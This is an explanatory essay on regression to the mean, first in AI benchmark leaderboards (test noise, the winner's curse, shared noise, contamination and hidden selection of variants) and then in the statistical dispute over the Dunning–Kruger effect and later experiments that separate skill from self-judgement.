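# Regression to the mean in AI model rankings and in the Dunning–Kruger effect

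## Why the best score on a noisy test is usually too high

Regression to the mean is a statistical effect in which people or things picked for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average when measured again. It happens to exam candidates, baseball players, patients with high blood pressure and AI models. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and websites rank the models by score on leaderboards. The top model often does worse on a held-out test, which consists of tasks that played no part in building, tuning or choosing it.

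Luck alone can produce a fall of this kind, though it can look like proof that the developer trained the model on the questions. (Psychologists have a parallel dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that poor performers overrate themselves the most.) *KohakuRAG* (2026), a paper about a system that answers questions from documents, analyzes a competition with a public leaderboard and a private one that came out later. The top twenty teams on the public leaderboard lost more points on the private questions than the teams below them. Teams in the middle and lower ranks, on average, held their scores or gained. Overconfident tuning by the leaders could explain their fall but not the gains further down.

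### A score as skill plus luck

Classical test theory, the older of the two main theories of psychological testing, starts from one equation:

X = T + E

Here X is the observed score. T is the true score, the average that a person or model would get over all the tasks the test could have drawn. E is the noise, X − T, which is positive for a lucky candidate and negative for an unlucky one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this idea to language models by treating the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. Users care about how a model does on the whole pool.

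The theory assumes that noise averages zero and has no correlation with true scores, so that good models are no luckier than bad ones. The variances then add up: var(X) = var(T) + var(E). Reliability, written r, is the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects differences in true scores:

r = var(T) / var(X)

If r is 1, every difference on the leaderboard is real, and if r is 0, the models are all equally good and their ranking is due to chance.

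Noise is uncorrelated with the true score but correlated with the observed score, which includes it. Schmukle (2025), in *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing*, gives this correlation as √(1 − r), where r is the test's reliability. So a candidate who scores above average probably had good luck, and one who scores below average probably had bad luck.

The expected retest score follows in two steps. The best straight-line prediction of T from X has a slope of cov(T, X) / var(X). Since X is T plus unrelated noise, cov(T, X) equals var(T), and the slope is simply r. A second test of the same kind then adds fresh noise, which averages zero, so the prediction for the second score is the same as the prediction for the true score:

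expected retest score = mean + r(X − mean)

Suppose the models on a leaderboard average 60 points, their true scores have a standard deviation of 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the observed scores is 16 + 9 = 25, so r = 16/25 = 0.64. A leader at 72 is 12 points above the mean. It should keep 64% of that lead on a retest, for an expected score of 60 + 0.64 × 12, or about 67.7. By the same arithmetic, a model at 48 should rise to about 52.3.

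These are averages, and a score can rise or fall on a single retest. If true scores and noise both follow normal curves, the leader in this example still has roughly a 13% chance of scoring above 72 the second time. The scores on the second leaderboard are as spread out as those on the first, because noise now raises other models' scores.

Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, apply the same calculation to baseball. Batting averages cluster around .260 with a standard deviation of about .0275, and their reliability from one year to the next is about .38. A player who hits .343 in one season, three standard deviations above the mean, should expect to hit about .291 in the next.

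Brennan (2022) points out in *Regressed Score Estimates* that the formula assumes a linear regression of true scores on observed scores, and that this innocuous-looking assumption conflicts with some traditional results of the theory. The assumption holds exactly for normal distributions but is only an approximation for a leaderboard with two or three models far ahead of the rest, where the formula may lower a truly exceptional model's estimated score too much. The estimate also depends on which group's mean is used, and a new model from a leading laboratory does not belong in a group of old, small models.

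### Galton's tall parents

The idea is older than test theory. In 1886 the English scientist Francis Galton, in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. On average, tall couples had tall children and short couples had short children, but the children's heights were only two-thirds as far from the population mean as the mid-parent height. Galton had seen the same pattern years earlier in plant seeds.

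Galton's explanation was biological. Children inherit partly from their parents and partly from remoter ancestors, whose average height is that of the whole population, and he compared the result to pouring water into wine. But his own table also ran backwards. The parents of an exceptionally tall man were, on average, only one-third as far above the mean as he was. Ancestry cannot account for that, since sons do not pass their height on to their parents. What accounts for both directions is that the two heights correlate imperfectly, so whoever picks an extreme value of one will find a less extreme value of the other. (The backward fraction is smaller because the average of two parents varies less than the height of one person.)

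Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, stresses that this is a point about statistics, not genetics. In the usual history, Galton came to see it that way after 1885, but Krashniak and Lamm (2021), in *Francis Galton's regression towards mediocrity and the stability of types*, argue that he did not.

Selection can create an apparent change where there was none. Senn simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions, with no treatment in between and no change in the population as a whole. On the first occasion, 285 people had a reading above 95, a common threshold for high blood pressure. A doctor who called back only those 285 would find their average had dropped by more than 2 points, but would not see the people whose pressure had risen from normal to high. A reader who follows only last month's top model to a new benchmark is in the same position.

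### How much luck a pass rate contains

For most benchmarks of AI models the noise is easy to estimate. Each task ends in a pass or a fail, and the score is the share of passes. If a model's pass rate is p and the test has n independent tasks, the standard error of the score, which is the typical size of E, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

In percentage points, this comes to:

| Number of tasks | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 70% | Pass rate 90% |
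|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true score. A model whose true score is 70% can therefore score anywhere from 54% to 86% on a test of 30 tasks through ordinary chance. On 500 tasks, the range narrows to between 66% and 74%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

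The formula assumes that questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. Some benchmarks include several questions about one passage of text, and some include the same question translated into many languages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions wrong, so the test provides less information than the same number of independent questions would. Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, and found them about three times as large as the formula gives.

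This noise comes partly from which tasks ended up in the test (sampling noise) and partly from the model's own inconsistency, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise. A language model asked the same question twice may answer it correctly once and wrongly once. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces only prediction noise. In an example of Miller's, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question six times removes five-ninths of the variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds. A laboratory that runs a benchmark many times and reports a very stable average may therefore still be reporting the result of a lucky draw of questions.

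### The winner's curse among equal models

The top score tends to be too high even when all the models are equally able, in which case the retest formula gives the leader no expected lead on a second test. Suppose ten models, each with a true score of exactly 70%, take a test of 100 questions, and we assume for now that their errors are independent. Each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is about 70 + 1.54 × 4.6, or 77%. The expected bottom score is about 63%.

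Only luck separates the winner from the loser. With r = 0, the retest formula predicts that both will score 70% on a new set of questions, a drop of seven points for the winner and a gain of seven for the loser. The winner's curse is the average amount by which the top observed score exceeds the winner's true score.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, derive the exact distribution of the top score. Their term for the mechanism is multiplicity, the way an unlikely outcome becomes likely when enough people try for it. Let P be the probability that one model makes at most z errors. The probability that all m models miss that mark is (1 − P)^m, so the probability that at least one of them reaches it is

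1 − (1 − P)^m

In the example above, a single 70% model has about a 7.5% chance of scoring 77 or better. The chance that at least one of ten such models does so is 1 − 0.925^10, or about 54%. Møllersen and Holsbø imagine 1,000 programs that each guess the results of 20 coin flips. Any one program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does is 18%. A reader of that leaderboard might then conclude that coin flips can be predicted with 90% accuracy.

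Their calculations also show that the curse grows with the number of models and shrinks with the number of questions. With 3,000 questions and models that all have a true score of 90%, the expected top score is 91.4% for 100 models, 91.7% for 1,000 and 92.0% for 5,000. Each additional model adds less than the one before. The number of questions matters more. With 1,000 models, the top score is expected to be 2.9 points too high on a test of 1,000 questions and just under 1 point too high on a test of 10,000. Ten times as many questions cut the error by a factor of about three, close to the square root of ten.

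Even an excess of one or two points matters, because new models are judged against the inflated score. Møllersen and Holsbø add to the thousand equal models one that is better by a statistically significant margin, with a true score of about 91%. The expected top score among the thousand is 91.7%, and the better model has only a 10% chance of beating it. The best model would therefore usually appear to fall short of the state of the art.

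### Noise that every model shares

The winner's curse is smaller on real leaderboards than in the ten-model example because the models all answer the same questions. If the draw happens to include many easy questions, every score goes up.

The noise has two parts, E = S + U, where S is the luck that all the models share and U is the luck specific to each model. S can make every score too high or too low, but it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the order of the models depends only on T + U.

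The size of the shared part depends on how similar the models are. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, question by question, and found that models of similar overall accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models was about equal to the variance of one model's score. It would be twice as large if the errors were independent, so as a rule of thumb, about half of the noise variance is shared. In the ten-model example, this reduces the relevant standard error from 4.6 points to about 3.2, and the expected top score from 77% to 75%.

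Differences in ability also shrink the curse, because a clearly weaker model is rarely lucky enough to come first. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated both effects for 1,000 models on 3,000 questions, with a best true score of 90%. The expected top score was 91.7% when the models were equally able and their errors were independent, and 91.0% when their true scores ranged from 87.5% to 90% and their errors were correlated. Even in the second, more realistic case, luck added a full point to the expected top score, on a test much longer than most benchmarks of AI agents.

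The same distinction applies to r in the retest formula. When every model on a leaderboard answers the same questions, r should reflect only the noise that the models don't share. Shared noise changes the mean score on the next test.

### Four causes of a fall on a held-out test

Luck is one of four main reasons a model may score lower on new questions than on the benchmark it led. More than one can affect the same score, but they leave different evidence.

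**Selection on noise** is the cause described so far. It makes leading models fall and trailing models rise, but leaves the field's average unchanged. The effect shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks. It disappears when the winner is chosen on one set of tasks and scored on a separate set, because luck on the first set does not carry over to the second. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) used this property to measure the effect. The study split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks into random halves 200 times, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. The first-placed model's score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average, and the second-placed model's by 1.43. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so the first-placed model's error on the full benchmarks would be perhaps 1.7 points. Random halves of one benchmark are equally old,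 equally public and, on average, equally hard, so it is difficult to attribute the gap to anything but selection. Xu and colleagues note that keeping a benchmark private does not remove this bias.

**Contamination** is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It inflates an exposed model's score wherever the model ranks, but only on questions that were available before its training ended. A larger test does not reduce the inflation if its answers leaked too, because a model that has memorised all 5,000 answers is as overrated as one that has memorised all 50. Splitting the benchmark into halves will not reveal contamination either, since both halves leaked. Overfitting to a test is a related problem, in which gains from tuning to one test do not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. A developer who keeps every change that happens to raise the score is also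 selecting on noise, and a longer test does reduce that part of overfitting.

Exposure to test questions may not change the ranking if most models have had about the same amount of it. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on 3,691 original questions and on paraphrases of them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no public model moved more than three places, while models that the researchers had contaminated on purpose moved sharply. However, a paraphrase keeps the original answer, so a model that had learned the problem and not just its wording could pass both versions.

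**A harder or different test** lowers every model's score, including those of models at the bottom and models that could not have seen the old questions. If the new questions are harder but of the same kind, the order should mostly survive. If they require different skills, the order may change for reasons other than luck or leaks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports on a competition for AI agents in which the average team score in the planning track fell by 11.3 points from the public to the private test. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69. Ranking the teams by a noisy score could not have caused the drop, because ranking does not change the average of the whole field. Harder private questions could have caused it, and so could most teams tuning their agents to the public test. In the execution track the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams that figure is indistinguishable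 from zero and too uncertain to interpret.

**Hidden selection** is the practice of testing several variants in private and publishing only the best, which creates a winner's curse within one company. A developer who tries ten equal variants on the 100-question test above, with independent errors, will publish a score of about 77% on average. A rival of the same ability who tries one variant will publish 70% on average. On new questions, the first developer's score falls by about seven points on average and the rival's average does not change, regardless of their leaderboard ranks. The fall should grow with the number of variants and shrink with the length of the test. Outsiders have trouble correcting for it because they need m, the number of attempts, to calculate the expected top score, and the public leaderboard shows only one attempt.

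## Kruger and Dunning's students and the statistical objection

Regression to the mean can also appear without a second test, when researchers pick out the people with the lowest scores and ask how well they thought they had done. In the best-known case, the Cornell University psychologists Kruger and Dunning tested undergraduates on humor, logic and grammar and asked them to rate themselves (*Unskilled and Unaware of It*, 1999). Students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile, meaning better than about 12% of the group, but on average they placed themselves at the 62nd.

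### Four tests at Cornell

In the humor study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and Kruger and Dunning scored them on how closely their ratings agreed with those of professional comedians. The other tests had right answers: 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school entrance exam, and another 84 answered 20 questions on English grammar. In the last study, 140 students attempted ten card puzzles. For each puzzle, they saw four cards and a rule about what was on the cards' two sides, and had to pick the cards that would test the rule.

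After each test, the students estimated their percentile for general ability in the subject. In the last three studies they also estimated their rank on the test and the number of questions they had got right. Kruger and Dunning then sorted the students by score into four groups, or quartiles, and compared each group's average score with its average self-rating. In the humor study, the bottom quartile scored at the 12th percentile and claimed the 58th. For the other three tests, the percentiles for general ability were:

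| Test | Bottom quartile's score | Bottom quartile's self-rating | Top quartile's score | Top quartile's self-rating | Self-rating of all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 12 | 68 | 86 | 74 | 66 |
| Grammar | 10 | 67 | 89 | 72 | 71 |
| Card puzzles | 13 | 55 | 90 | 76 | 64 |

Dividing the students into quarters by score almost completely determines the score columns, so only the self-ratings could have come out differently. As an essay in Scientific American points out, the bottom quarter of any group does better than about 12.5% of it on average, by definition.

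The estimates of correct answers are easier to interpret. In the logic study, students in the bottom quartile got 9.6 questions right on average and thought they had got 14.2. Those in the top quartile got 16.9 right and thought they had got 14.0, so the best and worst students gave almost the same estimate. Students in the grammar study had a better idea of how they had done. Their estimates correlated with their scores at 0.54, and the top quartile's average estimate was only half a question too high. These groups were small, and the bottom quartile for logic had just 11 students.

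### The skill needed to do a task and the skill needed to judge it

Kruger and Dunning argue that doing a task well and judging how well it was done often require the same skill. A person needs a knowledge of grammar to write a correct sentence and needs the same knowledge to notice an incorrect one. Someone who lacks it will make mistakes and also fail to see them, which Kruger and Dunning call a dual burden. They say such people lack metacognition, the ability to judge the quality of one's own performance. In their view, students in the top quartile judged their own answers well but underrated themselves because they wrongly assumed that their classmates had done about as well.

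Two further experiments tested this explanation. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, the 17 students in the bottom quartile and the 19 in the top quartile came back to grade five of their classmates' tests. The grades the top students gave correlated with the real scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. All of them then looked at their own tests again. Having seen weaker work than their own, the top students raised their estimates of their rank, but the bottom students did not lower theirs.

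Luck on a student's own test does not affect how well they grade other people's tests, so this result is harder to explain by regression to the mean. It shows that students who know less grammar are worse at marking it, but not why they overrate themselves, since a poor marker could just as easily mark too harshly.

The other experiment used the card puzzles. After the test and the first self-ratings, a random half of the students spent about ten minutes on a booklet that taught them how to solve such puzzles, while the other half did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong and rated themselves again. Students in the bottom quartile had solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten. After the training, the trained students in this group lowered their average guess of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, and their estimated rank on the test from the 51st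 percentile to the 32nd. The untrained students in the group raised their average guess from 5.8 to 6.3.

Kruger and Dunning saw this as their best evidence against regression. Training cannot change the luck in a test a student has already taken, so the change in self-ratings does rule out luck as the only cause. But the booklet in effect taught students the answers, and anyone who learns the answers can see that their earlier answers were wrong. A critic who thinks everyone judges poorly without information would expect the same result.

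The study's measure of metacognition also has a problem. Kruger and Dunning counted how many of the ten answers each student correctly marked as right or wrong. Everyone in the top quartile had solved all ten puzzles, so a top student who marked every answer as right would score a perfect 10, while a typical bottom student who did the same would score about 0.3. The untrained bottom students' low average of 3.5 may reflect their wrong answers more than any special weakness in judging them.

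### How bad luck comes to look like overconfidence

The statistical objection concerns how Kruger and Dunning built their charts. They sorted students into quartiles by observed score, X = T + E, which put many unlucky students in the bottom quartile and many lucky ones in the top. They then subtracted the same noisy score from each student's self-estimate, Y, to get the error in that estimate, Y − X. In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, the psychologists Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala call this reuse of the score double-dipping.

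Suppose that every student knows his or her true score exactly and reports it. The error then comes out as

Y − X = T − (T + E) = −E

A student who knows their true score exactly appears to overestimate by four points after losing four to bad luck, and to underestimate by four after gaining four to good luck. If test scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 60, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.7, the bottom quartile averages 47.3 on the test. The retest formula gives these students an average true score of 51.1, so they appear to overestimate themselves by an average of 3.8 points. The top quartile appears to underestimate itself by the same amount.

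Whether this is a false result depends on what the students were estimating. If they were rating their general ability at logic, they should report T, and the chart wrongly shows their correct answer as an error. If they were estimating their score on that day's test, they should report X. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, a post on the blog Replication Index, points out that a student who got 60% of the questions right did get 60% right, even if luck played a part. The unlucky student's overestimate is then a real mistake, but it comes from not knowing which guesses failed, and good students have the same difficulty.

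### Why the bottom quartile errs more than the top

Kruger and Dunning raised the objection themselves in 1999 and accepted that regression made some overestimation by the lowest scorers almost inevitable. They answered that regression should affect both ends equally, whereas the bottom quartile's errors were nearly four times as large as the top quartile's.

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, explained the imbalance more simply by combining regression with people's general tendency to rate themselves above average, called the better-than-average effect. (Krueger and Kruger are different people.) The better-than-average effect raises everybody's self-rating, which adds to the overestimation at the bottom and offsets some of the underestimation at the top.

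The Cornell figures allow a simple check. The average percentile in any group is 50, so the general bias is the average self-rating minus 50. Subtracting it from each quartile's error gives:

| Test | General bias | Bottom quartile's error | Top quartile's error | Bottom, without the bias | Top, without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +16 | +56 | −12 | +40 | −28 |
| Grammar | +21 | +57 | −17 | +36 | −38 |
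| Card puzzles | +14 | +42 | −14 | +28 | −28 |

The imbalance disappears for grammar and the card puzzles, but some of it remains for logic, the smallest of the three studies. In their own replication, Krueger and Mueller also found that the errors became symmetric once they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect. They tested several variables that might link low skill to inflated self-ratings, as the metacognitive explanation requires, and found no evidence that any of them did.

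This is a strong reply to the argument from asymmetry, but it is not purely statistical, because it relies on the better-than-average effect. That effect is a fact about people that needs explaining, and Kruger and Dunning had suggested that poor metacognition among the unskilled partly explains it.

### The reply about unreliable tests

Krueger and Mueller had argued that an unreliable test makes the worst students look worse than they are and the best look better. They had also argued that the pattern follows from any weak relation between self-estimates and scores, even if the test is perfect. According to *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, Kruger and Dunning's reply, also published in 2002, dealt only with the first argument. They agreed that unreliability could contribute to the errors but argued that it could not account for all of them.

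Researchers can check this objection by estimating a test's reliability and correcting for it. Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008), including Dunning and Kruger, did so with students' estimates of their exam results, and the correction barely reduced the bottom students' overestimation. A defender of the effect, replying to McIntosh and Della Sala in The Psychologist, complained that they had ignored research that contradicts them.

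The original logic study allows a rough estimate of how much noise mattered. Students got 12.9 of the 20 questions right on average, or about 65%. The formula for the noise in a pass rate gives a standard error of about 2.1 questions. The gap between the top and bottom quartiles suggests that the scores had a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the reliability was roughly 0.45. The bottom quartile was 3.3 questions below the mean, and noise would account for about 1.8 of those. These students overestimated their scores by 4.6 questions, so noise in the test could explain about 40% of their error. By the same calculation, noise could explain about one question of the 5.2-question overestimate on the card puzzles.

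So the reply was right about the tests, but it left Krueger and Mueller's other point unanswered. The covariance between a student's score and the error in the self-estimate is

cov(X, Y − X) = cov(X, Y) − var(X)

Dividing by var(X) gives the slope of a line through the errors, which is 1 less than the slope of self-estimates on scores. If students who score ten points higher rate themselves only three points higher, the errors fall by seven points over the same range. This calculation doesn't correct for the test's noise. If a group's self-estimates rise more slowly than its scores, low scorers will overestimate by more than high scorers.

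Dunning replied in a 2011 review that calling the pattern regression to the mean only relabels it, and that someone still has to explain why people's estimates are so loosely tied to their performance. That is fair, but the regression account does differ from Kruger and Dunning's. It assumes that good and bad performers are equally poor judges of themselves, while theirs requires bad performers to be worse judges. The quartile chart looks much the same in both cases.

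### What the random-data argument assumes

Several critics made the point with invented data. Ackerman, Beier and Bowen (2002) drew 500 pairs of random numbers correlated at 0.19, with one number in each pair standing for knowledge and the other for self-rated knowledge. They sorted the pairs into quartiles by the first number. The bottom quartile averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the mean in knowledge but only 0.21 below it in self-rating, and the top quartile was further above the mean in knowledge than in self-rating. These gaps appeared even though no simulated person had worse judgement than any other.

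In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (2022), an essay on the blog Economics from the Top Down, Blair Fix goes further and imagines 1,000 people whose test scores, x, and self-ratings, y, are unrelated random numbers. A plot of y − x against x still shows a steep downward line, because x appears on both axes. Fix concludes that the Dunning–Kruger effect "has nothing to do with human psychology."

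The mathematics is right, but the conclusion does not follow. If people knew their own scores, y would equal x, everyone's error would be zero, and there would be no downward line. Fix's line appears only because he assumes that his imaginary people know nothing about how good they are, which is a drastic psychological claim. The worst performers among them really do overrate themselves, by 37.5 percentile points on average if both sets of numbers run evenly from 0 to 100.

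Part of the disagreement is over what "the Dunning–Kruger effect" means. Fix's random data contain the effect if it is the fact that poor performers overrate themselves, but not if it is the theory that poor performers are worse than others at judging themselves. The argument is valuable because it shows that the chart is no evidence for that theory.

Random data also differ from the real results in two ways. Their errors are equal at the top and the bottom, unlike the Cornell students' errors, and they imply that self-ratings are worthless. Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues (2017), whom Fix's essay credits with debunking the effect, agree in *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations* that random noise can produce the familiar chart. But they compared 1,154 people's scores on a science literacy test with their self-ratings on the same 25 items,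 and concluded that self-ratings generally reflect real competence.

### Noise in the test and flat self-estimates

When researchers plot self-ratings against test scores, the ratings can look too flat because noise in the test distorts the measurement, or because people's estimates actually rise too little with their true skill.

A short formula separates them. Let b be the number of points by which self-estimates rise, on average, for each extra point of true score, and let r be the test's reliability. Provided that self-estimates do not pick up the luck in the score, they rise by b × r points for each extra point of observed score. The shortfall from a slope of 1 is

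1 − br = (1 − r) + r(1 − b)

The first term on the right is the error from noise in the test, and the second is the error from flat self-estimates. In the earlier example, r was 0.7 and the bottom quartile scored 12.7 points below the mean. If b is 0.3, this quartile overestimates by 10 points, 3.8 from the first term and 6.2 from the second. If a better-than-average effect also raises everyone's self-estimate by 5 points, the bottom quartile overestimates by 15 points and the top underestimates by 5, which is close to the lopsided pattern Kruger and Dunning found.

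Random error in people's self-estimates is not enough to flatten the line. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, simulated 1,000 people who took a test that measured skill perfectly but estimated themselves with random errors whose standard deviation was twice that of the scores. The errors were as likely to be too high as too low at every level of skill, so they averaged out and the line stayed about as steep as it was without them. It flattened when the researchers added noise to the test or pulled each person's estimate towards the average.

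A pull of that kind can be reasonable. Greenberg and Cobeta give the example of someone who has never played darts. The person's best first guess is that they have average ability, and three bad throws should lower that guess only a little. A very bad player with little experience will therefore guess too high, and a very good one too low. This would be a real feature of how people judge themselves, but it wouldn't require them to be irrational, or the unskilled to be especially unaware of their own ability.

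Greenberg and Cobeta also gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 people in the United States. People in the bottom quartile put themselves at the 63rd percentile, and those in the top quartile put themselves at the 70th. Greenberg and Cobeta estimate that their test has a correlation of 0.75 with general intelligence. If test scores and intelligence both follow normal curves, people who knew their intelligence exactly would have put themselves at about the 22nd percentile in the bottom quartile and the 78th in the top. By this calculation, test noise accounts for about 10 of the 50 points by which people in the bottom quartile overrated themselves. Greenberg and Cobeta are more cautious and do not estimate how much of the overrating comes from noise. But they reproduced their results with a simulation that pulled everyone's estimate towards the average and then raised all the estimates equally.

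### Limits at 0 and 100

Another statistical explanation is that test scores have a minimum and a maximum. A student who will score 5 out of 100 can guess at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, argue that such limits are enough to produce the whole pattern, even without a noisy test or a pull towards the average.

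Magnus and Peresetsky used the predictions of 665 economics students in Moscow, who guessed their grade out of 100 halfway through a statistics exam. A guess within three points of the real grade earned a bonus point. On average, the students predicted 38.6 and got 39.8, so they were not overconfident as a group. Magnus and Peresetsky then shifted each year's predictions so that the average prediction equaled the average grade, which removed any general bias from the data.

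Their model starts from a student's private estimate,

y* = x + ε

where x is the real grade and ε is a random error with the same spread for every student. If y* falls below 0, the student reports 0, and if it rises above 100, the student reports 100. Statisticians call this censoring. It cuts off the weakest students' lowest guesses, so their average prediction goes up, and it lowers the average for the strongest students in the same way. Since students rarely predict exactly 0 or 100, a second version of the model replaces each impossible guess with one at a random distance inside the limit.

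Magnus and Peresetsky report a nearly perfect fit and conclude that "there is an effect, but it does not reflect human nature." The estimates behind that fit are less convincing. When they chose the values that made the individual predictions most likely, the standard deviation of ε was 12.7 points, close to the actual spread of the students' errors, about 13. But the resulting curve did not follow the data well for high grades. They got the close fit by choosing the values that brought the curve nearest to a smoothed line through the data, and that required a standard deviation of 29.6, more than twice the actual spread.

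The difference matters because limits have little effect on small errors. In the version with fixed limits, a student with a grade of 20 would predict 20.3 on average if the standard deviation were 12.5, the estimate for that version, and 24.4 if it were 29.6. At the more realistic value of 12.5, the limits produce almost no overestimation except among students with grades very close to zero.

Even a perfect fit would not rule out a psychological cause. Magnus and Peresetsky found that quite different settings of the model gave almost identical curves, so the shape of the curve cannot identify the process behind it. The model also does not explain the students' errors. It assumes that ε has the same spread for everyone, which rules out Kruger and Dunning's proposal that weak students misjudge themselves more than strong ones do.

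Fixed limits alone could not have produced the Cornell results either. As the errors in the model grow, more guesses land on 0 or 100, in nearly equal numbers, and a weak student's average guess rises towards 50 but never passes it. The bottom quartiles at Cornell rated their ability between the 55th and 68th percentiles, so the model could match their ratings only if it also included a general tendency to overrate oneself.

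## Experiments that measure skill and self-judgement separately

The quartile chart cannot show whether poor performers are worse judges of themselves than good ones, so later experiments measured skill, performance and self-judgement separately. In the most thorough of these, *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues gave reasoning puzzles to 151 current and former university students. The journal had accepted their analysis plan before they collected any data, which left them little room to pick a convenient one afterwards.

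### One set of puzzles for skill, another for error

McIntosh and colleagues used 48 baseline puzzles to measure skill and 90 others to measure performance. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and participants chose the missing shape from two candidates. After each of the 90 performance puzzles, they rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 4. At the end, they gave a relative estimate of their performance on the 90 puzzles, as a rank among 100 Edinburgh students, and an absolute estimate, as a score from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

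Separate sets of puzzles prevent double-dipping. A student who has bad luck on the baseline puzzles will look less skilled than they are, but that luck has no effect on the later score that the researchers compare with the self-estimate. (Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, keeps public and private scores apart for a similar reason.)

The earlier formula shows how much this should matter. Again, r is the test's reliability and b is the number of points by which self-estimates rise for each extra point of true score. With one test for both purposes, overestimation grows by 1 − br points for each point that a student scores below the mean. With two equally reliable tests, it grows by

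r − br = r(1 − b)

The difference between the two slopes is 1 − r, the part due to noise in the test. In the earlier example, with r = 0.7 and b = 0.3, the bottom quartile overestimated by 10 points. On a second test the same students would score 3.8 points higher on average, so their overestimate would shrink to 6.2 points.

In the Edinburgh study, less skilled participants still overestimated themselves more. The rank correlation between skill and error was −0.57 for relative estimates and −0.43 for absolute ones. Scores on the two sets of puzzles had a rank correlation of 0.75, so the puzzles measured a fairly stable skill. Feld and colleagues (2017) had already found a similar pattern when they sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses and asked them to estimate an exam result. The effect was weaker than with double-dipping but did not disappear.

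Researchers can also keep a single test and correct for its unreliability. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) did this in *Why the unskilled are unaware* with 124 psychology students who estimated their results straight after an exam. They used a reliability of 0.52, the correlation between the students' ranks on this exam and on another five weeks later. The bottom quartile had overestimated their rank by 49 percentile points, and the correction reduced this by only about 5 points. It reduced the overestimate of their score from 8.4 points out of 40 to 7.2. At a student debating tournament, where the judges' scores had a reliability of 0.85, the correction made almost no difference.

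These figures understate how much bad luck the bottom students had. The correction gives the expected error of a student whose true score is 22.2, the bottom quartile's average on the exam. But the students in that quartile probably had higher true scores than that. With a class average of 28.5 and a reliability of 0.5, the retest formula gives them an average true score of a little over 25, so noise would account for about 3 points of their overestimate. That figure may be too high, since some students' ability will have changed between the exams. In both calculations, noise explains less than half of the error.

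### Confidence in right and wrong answers

What remains could still come from poor metacognition, but a single guess at a total score is a bad way to measure that, because the guess can be right by luck. McIntosh and colleagues instead used the 90 confidence ratings to measure metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. People who judge their own answers well are more confident when they are right.

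Low sensitivity need not mean poor self-judgement. Someone who guesses at every puzzle cannot know which guesses were right, however good they are at judging themselves. The researchers therefore compared each participant's sensitivity with the information that the participant had to work with. They measured that information by d′, which is 0 for pure guessing and rises with the accuracy of the answers. From the confidence ratings they calculated meta-d′, the value of d′ at which a perfect judge of their own answers would give ratings as informative as the participant's. The ratio

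meta-d′ / d′

is metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the participant's confidence made full use of the available information.

They also measured metacognitive bias, the general tendency to feel confident. They averaged each participant's confidence in right answers and in wrong answers separately, then took the midpoint of the two averages. Without this step, good performers would seem more confident just because more of their answers were right.

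| Measure | What it captures | Rank correlation with performance (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity | How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.66 |
| Metacognitive efficiency | How fully confidence uses the available information | −0.13 |
| Metacognitive bias | General level of confidence | 0.30 |

Poor performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but only because they knew less about the answers. In the stronger form of Kruger and Dunning's theory, people get better at judging their work as they get better at doing it, so their efficiency (how well they judge their answers, given how much they know) should rise with performance. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between efficiency and performance runs from −0.29 to 0.05, which allows at most a very weak positive relationship. Poor performers were also less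 confident than good ones.

The worst performers may still have been overconfident. They did little better than chance, yet their average confidence was about 2.3 out of 4. McIntosh and colleagues answer that the best performers were about equally confident in their wrong answers, and that people may take the lowest rating to mean they are sure they are wrong. That is plausible, but a rating of 2.3 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right, so the scale cannot show whether the worst performers were overconfident.

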